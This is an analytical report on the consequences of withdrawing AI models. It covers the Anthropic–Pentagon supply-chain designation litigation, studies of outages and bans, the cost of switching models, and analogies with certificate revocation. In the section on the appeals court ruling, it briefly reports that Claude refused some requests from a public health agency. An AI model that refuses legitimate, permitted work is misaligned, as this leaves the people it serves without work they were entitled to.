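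Customers were more nervous. According to the district court, more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the consequences of being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, even though that work had nothing to do with defence. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

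Those losses don't seem to have reached that scale. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the two posts and the designation under the defence procurement law. The administration then allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The government later argued that Anthropic's rising value proved it had suffered little harm, and Lin answered that the rise reflected her order. She was probably right in part, but demand for Claude was also growing very quickly for other reasons.

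### Two courts and two definitions of risk

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticising official policy. She based much of her reasoning on the department's own conduct. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government also kept discussing how it might use Mythos. Lin thought nobody would do either of these things with a company they suspected of sabotage.

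The appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September under the 2018 law. In April, the court had refused to suspend Anthropic's designation during the case. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during a conflict.

The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The defence procurement law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law is broader and refers to "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its use, as quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange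 or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. On that reading, a supplier can pose a supply-chain risk without a bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Anthropic had shown that it could not access a model once the department had installed it. An installed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic has no switch to turn it off. But the appeals court considered the next version, which Anthropic would shape through training. The department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", the majority wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A supplier's ability to influence its own future models can therefore count as a security risk.

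The majority also cited evidence of actual refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. In January 2026 an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president. Lin gave both incidents little weight because Anthropic had worked to fix the first problem and Amodei had told the department that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

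The judges also disagreed about why the government had acted. The appeals court noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the department acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term (Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage). Lin thought the publicity had made the difference, since Anthropic had kept the same limits for two years while receiving praise and security clearances. If Lin was right, a lab could protect itself somewhat by refusing quietly, but on the appeals court's account the refusal itself was enough to make the government act.

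In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deceptive and subversive acts, and that Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Her argument could extend to a lab that tells the Pentagon it may withdraw a model if it finds a serious flaw. Withdrawing the model would deny the department its use, and under the majority's reading the lab's good intentions would not matter. The court did not decide such a case, and the law also requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But a lab that wanted military contracts would now have a reason to leave a withdrawal clause out of them.

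On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the court decides. The government maintains that Lin's ruling doesn't affect that designation, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

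### How quickly the Pentagon left

On 15 June the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since the dispute (Roytburg 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). That was 108 days after Hegseth's post. At that pace, the whole move would take about 162 days, slightly less than the 180 the department had allowed. The last third would probably go more slowly, since offices tend to move the easy work first.

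The figure comes from the department, which published it three days after the government had forced Fable 5 offline, while Hegseth was celebrating the break with Anthropic. The department did not define a workflow, so a tool that summarises emails and a system that analyses intelligence for a commander might each count as one. It also did not say whether the replacements worked as well or how much the change had cost.

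Several civilian agencies had moved faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury removed it from its systems within a week. Staff at the health department, by contrast, were told to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency that mainly uses Claude as a chatbot can block it in an afternoon, but removing Claude from other software requires first finding where it has been built in.

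The department had advantages that most customers lack. It could order thousands of offices to switch providers, and it already had contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI announced a new agreement with it within hours of the break with Anthropic. Still, about a third of the work may have depended on Claude in mid-June. The department said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", which suggests it had learned from the dispute that it was more dependent than it wanted to be.

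When a customer leaves over several months, the lab has time to find others. Anthropic's direct agreement with the department was worth at most $50 million per half-year, or 0.3% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. Counting sales through contractors would raise that share, but not enough for the loss to threaten the company.

### Why OpenAI's board gave way and Anthropic didn't

The two disputes probably differed mainly because OpenAI could not operate without its staff, while Anthropic could operate without the Pentagon. In both, the lab's governing body had the legal power to decide. OpenAI's directors used that power against the wishes of the people who ran the models, and had nobody to replace those staff. Anthropic's leaders could keep their policy without the Pentagon's cooperation, and there is no sign that their own employees opposed them.

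Anthropic had also discussed the two limits with the department for months and could explain each in a sentence, so customers, rivals' employees and retired officers knew what they would be supporting. OpenAI's directors gave a single vague reason for the dismissal. Nadella testified that he couldn't get a clear explanation from them, and he concluded that jealousy or poor communication had led to it. A fuller explanation might not have won over employees with shares to sell, but it could have divided them.

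The courts helped Anthropic because the government had to act within the law. Lin's first order came 27 days after Hegseth's post, soon enough to calm customers and contractors. OpenAI's directors had no equivalent remedy because employees were free to resign and Microsoft was free to hire them, which left no unlawful act for a judge to block. The dispute also lasted only four days, too short for a lawsuit.

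The Pentagon could also do Anthropic far more harm by turning its other partners against it than it could as a customer. Hegseth tried this when he told contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Microsoft had weakened OpenAI's board in 2023 by giving the company's staff somewhere to go. In 2026 Microsoft, Amazon and Google kept supplying and selling Claude, which left Anthropic's leaders free to refuse the Pentagon. Those leaders might have chosen differently if the three companies had cut off Anthropic's computing power that weekend, either by choice or because the government had found a lawful way to force them.

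## Outages, bans and surveys: how much businesses depend on one model

The Pentagon took months to move most of its AI work off Claude, but few customers are as large or have such political reasons to leave. Bans and outages are better evidence of how ordinary users cope with losing a model, because they cut off thousands of people at once for reasons unrelated to their work. Researchers can then compare those users with similar people who kept access.

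### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from the start of April 2023 until late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used public GitHub records to compare more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

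The 50% fall was from a low base. On an average day, about 2.4% of the programmers who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, a finished version of a program that others can download. The ban cut that figure by about 1.2 percentage points, but the fall was no longer significant over the next three business days. Broader measures of these programmers' output showed no significant change, and the ban had no detectable effect on people who listed no organisation.

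Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and looked at four working days before the ban and four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italians closed fewer issues (bug reports and other listed tasks). Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days after the ban, but this gain then shrank. ChatGPT may have been slowing them down with its mistakes or distracting them.

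Neither paper measures what happens when people lose AI altogether. GitHub's Copilot assistant, which used OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy during the ban, and so did rival chatbots. Italians also searched much more for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location. The ban mostly shows that programmers in 2023 could manage without one website when they had several substitutes.

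Investors reacted far more strongly. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in Italian firms with high exposure to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in firms with low exposure. Lost work alone could hardly explain this gap, because a company priced at 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Investors may have feared a much longer ban or stricter rules afterwards. A lab's shareholders could overreact to a short withdrawal in the same way.

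### When the newest model disappears

By 2026 many programmers were handing whole tasks to AI agents, so the suspension of Fable 5 is a closer guide to current dependence. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days on sale and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, and checked whether each one was merged within seven days.

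While Fable 5 was available, it was listed as the model in 82% of the first group's pull requests. During the suspension that share fell to 0.9%, and Opus 4.8 was listed in 75%. The switch had little visible effect on their work, even though Fable 5 had scored about 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on a standard programming test. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests that were merged by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). The programmers opened 4.8 pull requests per day before Fable 5's release and 5.0 per day during the suspension.

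This is good evidence that most programmers can lose a brand-new model without much harm if a slightly older one remains. It weakens the case for keeping a risky new model on sale to spare customers disruption. But programmers were already merging more than 90% of their pull requests before Fable 5 came out, so the merge rate could not have risen much. In a sample that Hua examined more closely, 95% of the merges were by the person who had proposed the change. A merge therefore shows that the author was satisfied, and a colleague might have been harder to please. The average also covers everyday work, so it is weak evidence about the security teams who wanted Fable 5 for their hardest problems.

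The programmers switched to another model from the same lab, which is about the easiest kind of switch. Hua could not tell which tool, if any, had produced most of their other pull requests, so some programmers may have moved work to OpenAI or Google undetected.

Many did not return to Fable 5 immediately. In the two weeks after it came back, only 27% of the group's pull requests named it. That figure is somewhat misleading, because a third of the pull requests credited Claude without naming a model, and most of these came from one programmer. Among the rest, Fable 5's share was about 41%, half of what it had been. The stricter safeguards and the limits on subscribers' use may have put some people off, and others may have found Opus 4.8 good enough. A lab that withdraws a model for a few weeks may therefore lose some of that model's users for longer, though it keeps their business if they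 settle on another of its models.

### When the whole service stops for a few hours

In an outage, users can lose all of a lab's models at once. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of AI outages and compared it with records of automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. Traders write small programs that look for price differences and trade on them without supervision. The blockchain records each new program's release and every trade it makes, so Wu could measure an outage's effect on writing software separately from its effect on running it.

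The number of accounts releasing a new trading program was a third below normal on the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic. It was equally low two days later, probably because the outage had interrupted programs at an earlier stage of development. Over four days, releases fell by about 15%, though the confidence interval runs from almost nothing to 31%. Programs already running kept trading at their normal rate.

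The drop was clearest for OpenAI. Traders released 32% fewer programs an hour than usual during its outages, but Wu found no significant fall after pooling the outages of all 17 labs in the registry. That may be because few of these traders used the smaller labs' models.

The trading programs kept running because they did not need an AI model to make a trade. They act within milliseconds, and a request to a model takes seconds. A product that sends each customer's question to a model would stop immediately. A lab's customers therefore lose much more if they use its model to run their software than if they use it only to build the software. If the lab withdraws its models for two weeks, a firm that only builds with them releases some new features late, while a firm that runs its customer service on them has nobody to answer customers.

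Some older evidence comes from financial markets. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines ChatGPT outages in 2023. During eight major ones, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% below average, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng teaches. A separate study, described in WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), found that small investors' trades usually followed the signals an AI would draw from the news, but stopped doing so when ChatGPT was down. Investors were evidently using the chatbot while trading, but postponing a trade may cost them very little.

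People can put off work for an afternoon more easily than for a month. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a South Korean study in which Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users, six of them students, to go without language models for four working days. Some postponed tasks until the study was over or dropped them. Others accepted lower quality, worked overtime, or asked colleagues for help, and two found this more useful than asking a chatbot. One participant said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due that week. A study of volunteers is therefore likely to miss the people who depend on AI most.

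Workers may also keep some of the skills they learn from using AI. Wu cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, they kept working at the faster pace they had reached with it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. A worker who hands the whole task to an agent would have less chance to learn.

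### How often the services fail

Wu's registry covers January 2025 to October 2026. The figures below count disruptions to developers' services that lasted between one and 24 hours. The last two columns are calculated from Wu's totals.

| Lab | Disruptions | Total hours | Average length | Share of the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838 | 2.8 hours | 5.2% |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887 | 5.1 hours | 5.5% |
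| xAI | 61 | 234 | 3.8 hours | 1.5% |
| Google | 37 | 218 | 5.9 hours | 1.4% |

Anthropic's customers faced a disruption every two or three days. Many would not have noticed, since a disruption can affect only one model or feature, or merely slow the service. Comparisons between labs are also rough, because the registry relies heavily on what each company publishes about its own failures. Wu lists 41 incidents of any length for Microsoft's and Amazon's AI model services combined, against 727 for Anthropic, but the clouds may be more reliable, report less, or both.

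Frequent short outages have one benefit for a lab that wants to be free to withdraw a model. Customers who lose service several times a month have a reason to set up a fallback, and they find out at the next outage whether it works.

A model can keep responding while the quality of its answers falls. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's internal records, notes that these services have such quality problems as well as the usual technical faults. Hua notes that in April 2026 a fault in Anthropic's coding tool affected the quality of work from two Opus models for several days. Software that switches to a second supplier when the first stops responding would not have reacted, because the models were still answering.

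### Does a second supplier protect a customer?

A second supplier helps a great deal if the two fail at different times. By Wu's figures, Anthropic's services were disrupted for the equivalent of about 460 hours a year. If OpenAI's disruptions were unrelated to Anthropic's, both would be disrupted at the same time for only about 25 hours a year.

Wu did not measure how often AI services failed together, but some failures appear to be related. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages at the same time on 3 September 2026, according to the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026). In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services. Among the disruptions in Wu's registry with a stated cause, 27% began at a cloud company or another supplier that the lab relied on. However, companies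 gave no cause in 95% of their status reports, so the 27% figure comes from a small and perhaps unusual group.

Two products from one lab offer less protection because they can fail together, as ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex did in July 2026 (OECD, *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services*, 2026). Buying the same model through two clouds can help if one cloud has an outage, but not if the lab withdraws the model everywhere.

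Customers should cope better if one lab deliberately withdraws its models than if a technical failure hits several labs at once, because one lab's safety problem needn't affect its rivals. But the rivals may not have enough capacity for everyone who switches. If Anthropic withdrew all its models for a month, most of its customers would turn to the same two or three competitors, and OpenAI was already short of capacity in September 2026. A customer that already had a contract and reserved capacity with a competitor would probably do better than one that opened an account on the day of the withdrawal.

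The technical handover can also fail. Many companies send their requests through a gateway, a service that passes them to another lab's model when the first is unavailable. *ContinuityBench* (2026) points out that these gateways pass on only the current request. If the failed supplier held the only record of the conversation, the new model receives only the customer's latest message. This isn't a problem for summarising one document at a time, but an agent halfway through a long negotiation needs the earlier messages to continue.

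Customers who rent access to an open model still depend on the company that hosts it, even if they seem to avoid depending on one lab. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, tested six open models at competing hosts and found large differences in quality and availability for the same model. One host's version was nearly normal on questions of knowledge but did very badly on problems that took several steps, so a quick test with a few factual questions would have missed the fault.

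### Who already uses several models?

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that applications on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from many labs, commonly used several models at once. Use of a new model rose quickly after its release and settled within weeks.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because they chose a service designed to make switching easy. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses later data from OpenRouter and notes that the data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts. It predicts that companies that have already tested and approved a model for a particular system will switch more slowly. Such companies are often a lab's most influential customers, and they may have the most to lose from a withdrawal.

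A business that uses several models may still lack a fallback. Its application might send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model from another lab. If the expensive model became unavailable, the cheap one might not be able to answer the hard questions.

Surveys of AI use can exaggerate dependence for a similar reason. Oh and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Microsoft, which sells AI to businesses, suggesting that three-quarters of knowledge workers used AI at work. Like OpenAI's count of its business customers, that figure mixes light users with heavy ones. Anthropic's 2025 survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers is more useful. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work to Claude, according to Hua. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models are useful, so it had little reason to understate the figure. People who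 still check and finish most of the work can carry on more easily when they lose access to the model, but agents have improved a great deal since that survey.

### What changes when the same software runs on another model

Companies that build on AI already have to switch models regularly. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering product, reports that the company has to migrate roughly every 12 months because old models are retired. Before each move, it must check answer quality, speed in every region it serves, and cost. It also has to adapt its prompts, the written instructions it gives the model, because a good model can look bad with prompts written for a different one. A company that does this every year has the procedures it would need if a model were suddenly withdrawn, but it is used to having months to carry them out.

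Several experiments have measured how well prompts work on a model they were not written for. The average effects are small:

- *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports that advice derived from a model's own earlier work raised its scores by 3.5 points on average, while advice derived from another model's work raised them by 1.3 points.
- In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which compared 11 models on a reasoning test, a prompt tuned for one model lowered the accuracy of the others by an average of 1.4%.
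- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes prompts that researchers had shortened as far as one model would allow. Most still worked on other models, but one failed on all five of the others.

The last result matters most to a company planning for an emergency. Moving a prompt to another model usually causes a loss small enough to tolerate for a few weeks, but a few prompts stop working altogether, and a company can't know whether it has any of these until it tests its prompts.

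Agents are harder to move to another model because they rely on control software that decides what the model should do next and checks its work. *StateM* (2026) describes one example. Its developers built the software around GPT-5.5, then tested it unchanged on other models using Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult computer tasks.

| Model | Without the control software | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.9% | 95.3% |
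| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.7% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.7% | 82.0% |

The software improved both of OpenAI's newer models but didn't improve the Chinese lab DeepSeek's model. Without the software, DeepSeek's model scored within about two points of Sol, so a company relying on those scores would expect to lose little by switching. With the software, switching would lower its agent's success rate from 95.3% to 82.0%, and the agent would fail almost four times as often.

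Suppose an insurer's agent handles 1,000 claims a day, the same success rates apply, and a clerk needs half an hour to deal with each claim the agent gets wrong. The agent would fail on 47 claims a day with Sol, and on 180 with DeepSeek's model and the same control software. The extra 133 claims would take about 66 hours of work a day, so the insurer would need roughly eight more clerks. It would need about 60 extra clerks without a fallback. The fallback would therefore save 86% of the extra work, slightly more than the 80% assumed in the earlier invented example.

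That saving depends on the insurer noticing which claims the weaker agent got wrong and having eight trained clerks to spare. The programmers who lost ChatGPT or Fable 5 could still write the code themselves, but if the insurer had already dismissed the people who used to handle claims, it could face a growing backlog after a week or two, even with a good fallback.

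## Comparable cases: security certificates and closed APIs

The insurer's fallback is imperfect because no second model behaves exactly like the first. A website can replace a lost security certificate more easily, because a new one does the same job. Even so, when suppliers have had to withdraw unsafe certificates, customers have fought for more time and sometimes got it.

A security certificate is a file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real website and encrypt the connection. A certificate authority issues it after checking that the applicant controls the site's domain name. If that check turns out to be faulty, or someone steals the site's secret key, the authority must revoke the certificate, declaring it invalid before it expires. Visitors may then see a security warning until the owner installs a replacement certificate.

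The CA/Browser Forum, a body of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the deadlines for revoking certificates. Authorities once had 24 hours to revoke a certificate for any of 15 problems, but the Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) relaxed the limit for cases with no immediate threat. Authorities must still revoke a certificate within 24 hours if its key is stolen or its domain check is unreliable. They have five days for lesser faults, including certificates that merely break the Forum's rules or the authority's own published policy, as Wilson (2024) explained in *Revocation Timelines*.

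Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla enforce these rules by deciding which certificate authorities their software trusts. If the main browsers reject an authority, its certificates become nearly worthless.

### DigiNotar and the Dutch government, 2011

An intruder reached the certificate servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, on 1 July 2011 and issued the first false certificate nine days later. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July but told neither Mozilla nor the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) identified 531 false certificates. Someone used one for Google's sites to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. The intruder had also tampered with DigiNotar's logs, so nobody could list every false certificate, and the only safe course was to stop trusting all DigiNotar certificates.

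DigiNotar had issued 57,956 certificates in the Netherlands, and the Dutch government relied on the company for many of its systems. The government announced on the night of 2 September that it would replace every DigiNotar certificate, but the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, soon warned that withdrawing them immediately would disrupt automated communication between computers. The vehicle registration agency, for example, had to switch at the same moment as every police force and insurer connected to it, according to the trade magazine CIO.

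Microsoft prepared an update that blocked DigiNotar worldwide, but held it back in the Netherlands for a week at the Dutch government's request (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*). Dutch users could install it manually in the meantime. Mozilla exempted certificates from the government's own programme because officials believed the intruder hadn't reached them. Mozilla dropped the exemption within days, after the government withdrew that assessment, according to its *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up*.

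Microsoft's delay was easy to defend because it lasted a week and covered one country. The Iranians the attacker had targeted got the update on time, and the Dutch bore most of the risk of the delay, which their government had requested. A lab that left a dangerous model running for one country's hospitals could not confine the risk to that country, because a user there could still harm people anywhere.

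DigiNotar went bankrupt that month. The Dutch state got through the week without major uncontrolled failures, but van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, listed the lack of an effective mitigation strategy among the weaknesses that had turned a problem into a disaster.

### Let's Encrypt leaves a million certificates in place, 2020

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that issues free certificates automatically, found a bug in its software on 29 February 2020. The software had sometimes failed to recheck the record in which a domain's owner states which authorities may issue certificates for it. The bug affected 3,048,289 certificates, and the deadline for revoking them was 5 March.

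Let's Encrypt thought real misuse unlikely and asked for an exemption. Mozilla replied that it never grants exemptions. A certificate authority must decide for itself whether obeying the deadline would do more harm than breaking it, and then explain its decision publicly.

By the deadline, Let's Encrypt had revoked 1,711,396 certificates, 56% of those due for revocation, according to the incident thread *Let's Encrypt*, which Josh Aas opened on Mozilla's bug tracker. These were mainly certificates that their owners had already replaced, along with the 445 riskiest, whose domain records barred Let's Encrypt from issuing them. Let's Encrypt left the other 1,336,893 in place, most of them on working websites. It argued that revoking those would lead many visitors to look up how to turn off their browser's revocation checks, and that few would turn them back on.

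This is a safety argument for delay, and it would apply to AI if users who lost a model turned to a less safe one. But it is also a convenient argument for a supplier that wants to please its customers. Let's Encrypt made it more credible by publishing its figures and revoking more certificates twice a week. Its certificates also lasted only 90 days, which limited the delay, and the last ones were gone by 29 May.

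### DigiCert, Alegeus and a court order, 2024

In July 2024 DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, found that it had been leaving an underscore out of a code it used to check who controlled a domain. The omission weakened the check, so the 24-hour limit applied. The error affected 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, according to heise's *DigiCert*. DigiCert wrote in its first incident report that it did "not expect to have a delayed revocation" (Rowley).

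DigiCert had reason to be strict, because a month earlier Google had announced that Chrome would stop trusting a rival authority, Entrust, after repeated failures that included late revocations. But many customers didn't see DigiCert's warning within the day, some took the email for a phishing attempt, and most still replaced certificates by hand.

Alegeus, which runs payment systems for employee health benefits, sued DigiCert in a federal court in Utah for breach of contract. About 20 hours after DigiCert's warning, the judge granted a temporary restraining order, which a court can issue before fully hearing both sides. The order barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates for up to seven days.

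Alegeus argued that millions of people might lose access to their healthcare accounts, while a week's delay would not harm DigiCert. Alegeus also had to coordinate the change with hundreds of clients, and its contracts generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), a blog post that quotes the filing, asks why Alegeus made such promises when it knew about the 24-hour rule.

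The main contract that Alegeus showed the court did not mention revocation. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), DigiCert later confirmed that Alegeus had also accepted terms allowing revocation, but the judge did not have all the documents. The slides acknowledge that the industry had to get better at explaining the public benefit of revocation. Nobody in court represented web users, whom the revocation rule protects.

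The order covered one customer, but within an hour DigiCert had decided to allow up to five days for others too. It had already spent hours discussing critical infrastructure with customers and browser makers, so the order was only part of the reason. At first DigiCert offered the delay only in "exceptional circumstances" (*DigiCert*, 2024, a thread that Jeremy Rowley opened on Mozilla's bug tracker), but requests arrived faster than staff could judge them. On 1 August it gave up sorting them and let everyone who hadn't finished wait until 3 August, according to the company's full report in that thread. Alegeus and DigiCert settled on 1 August, and DigiCert met the new deadline.

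Google told DigiCert that it couldn't grant an exception, but that it wouldn't punish the company for this delay alone. Google, the outside enforcer, therefore left DigiCert much of the discretion that a lab has.

Practitioners disagreed about whether the delay mattered. One pointed out that Alegeus had confirmed in court that its certificates were genuine, so leaving them in place for a few days posed little obvious risk. In a discussion begun by Ladd (2024), *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system*, the engineer Matt Palmer thought that anyone who claimed a faulty certificate was safe should have to prove it. He compared revocation to suspending a reckless driver's licence before a crash. DigiCert's experience supports Palmer in one practical respect, because a supplier with thousands of customers can't assess each one's risk in a day.

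Another critic argued that DigiCert should have revoked all the affected certificates before telling anyone. That would have left no time for a lawsuit, but also no time to protect the healthcare accounts.

### Stricter rules, and more practice

Mozilla tightened its policy from 15 March 2025. It restated that it grants no exceptions and now requires certificate authorities' contracts to oblige customers to cooperate with revocation deadlines. Authorities must also plan and test revoking large numbers of certificates, and outside assessors check the plans (Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices*). During the consultation, one participant objected to revoking working certificates as a test because existing customer contracts did not provide for it (*MRSP 3.0*).

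The CA/Browser Forum then extended the planning duty to every authority that issues website certificates. Its *Ballot SC-089* (2025) required them to declare by 1 December 2025 that they had a plan, and requires them to test it every year. No member voted against the ballot, and only Entrust abstained.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) may matter more. It reduces the maximum life of a certificate in stages, from 398 days to 47 by 2029. Owners who must replace certificates eight times a year will have to automate the work, and they can then use the same automation in an emergency.

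Results so far are mixed. The Chinese authority SHECA missed a revocation deadline on 13 October 2025 and postponed the remaining revocations to 21 October (wangjiatai, 2025, *SHECA*). In July 2026 the Greek authority HARICA had to revoke nearly four months' worth of certificates issued to research and education networks, and gave customers about five days to replace them. Some administrators had just renewed their certificates because of an earlier fault and had to renew them again, according to CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026).

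The rule can also burden customers when there is little danger. In April 2026, SSL.com revoked certificates in bulk over a fault that it said was not a security issue (*Compliance Update*, 2026). A fixed deadline prevents long arguments about risk, but it also forces some revocations that do not improve security.

### Facebook, Twitter and Reddit restrict their APIs

Social media platforms have often gained from closing or repricing an API, so their stated reasons are harder to trust than those of a certificate authority, which gains nothing by revoking a certificate.

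| Change | Notice | Hit hardest | What the platform conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook ends access to data about users' friends, 2014–15 | One year | Apps built on that data, including several for job hunters | Up to six more months for 61 companies |
| Facebook restricts data on events, groups and pages, April 2018 | None for some functions | Event, group and dating apps | Access for some apps after a review |
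| Twitter blocks rival apps for reading it, January 2023 | None | Tweetbot and Twitterrific | Nothing |
| Twitter ends most free access, 2023 | One week at first, later extended | Researchers and small developers | A limited free tier; free access for public alerts |
| Reddit starts charging, July 2023 | 30 days from learning the price | Apollo and similar apps | Free access for non-commercial accessibility apps and many moderation tools |

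Facebook cited privacy as its reason for restricting access in 2014. Six4Three, whose app searched for friends' swimsuit photos, lost its product and sued. A British parliamentary committee later published internal emails from the lawsuit. They showed that Facebook had let some large partners, such as Airbnb and Netflix, keep fuller access, and that executives had discussed tying access to advertising spending. Facebook said it had never adopted that plan. Some large partners got exemptions that small ones did not, as the theory of dependence would predict.

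The year's notice also harmed Facebook's users, because it let existing apps keep collecting data about users' friends until April 2015, though new apps could no longer get most of this data. In the summer of 2014, one existing app used this access to collect data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook later estimated that the app might have taken the data of up to 87 million people. When the scandal broke in 2018, Facebook cut off several kinds of access on the day it announced the change, and some users of the dating app Tinder couldn't log in.

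Twitter cut off Tweetbot and Twitterrific so abruptly that their makers, facing refunds they could hardly afford, asked subscribers to waive them. Academic researchers protested against the new API prices with little success. But New York's public transport authority stopped posting service alerts on Twitter on 27 April 2023, and within a week Twitter had restored free access for public bodies that post transport, weather and emergency alerts.

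Reddit set a price of $12,000 for 50 million API requests. Apollo, an app for reading Reddit, made about 7 billion requests a month, so it would have owed about $20 million a year. From 12 June, more than 8,000 Reddit communities shut their pages to outsiders in protest, most of them for two days. Chief executive Steve Huffman told staff that the protest would pass. Reddit kept its price, and Apollo closed on 30 June.

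Reddit's protesters could complain but could not easily leave, because no other site had the same communities. New York's transport authority could withhold something that Twitter's users needed. Most AI customers are better placed than Apollo was, since other labs sell similar models. A lab therefore could not ignore protests as freely as these platforms did, though it can be just as abrupt with a single integrator, as Anthropic was with Windsurf.

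### Parler asks a court to restore its hosting

Amazon Web Services (AWS) stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, on 10 January 2021, four days after the attack on the US Capitol. AWS had warned Parler several times about posts that broke AWS's rules. Parler sued for breach of contract, antitrust violations and interference with its business, and asked the court to order AWS to reinstate it (*Court Rejects Parler’s Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*).

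Parler said its contract gave it 30 days to correct any breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January to order AWS to reinstate Parler. Parler did not deny that its users had broken the rules, and she found that the contract let AWS suspend it immediately. She also rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent content, according to Legal IT Insider's *Judge denies Parler’s request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*.

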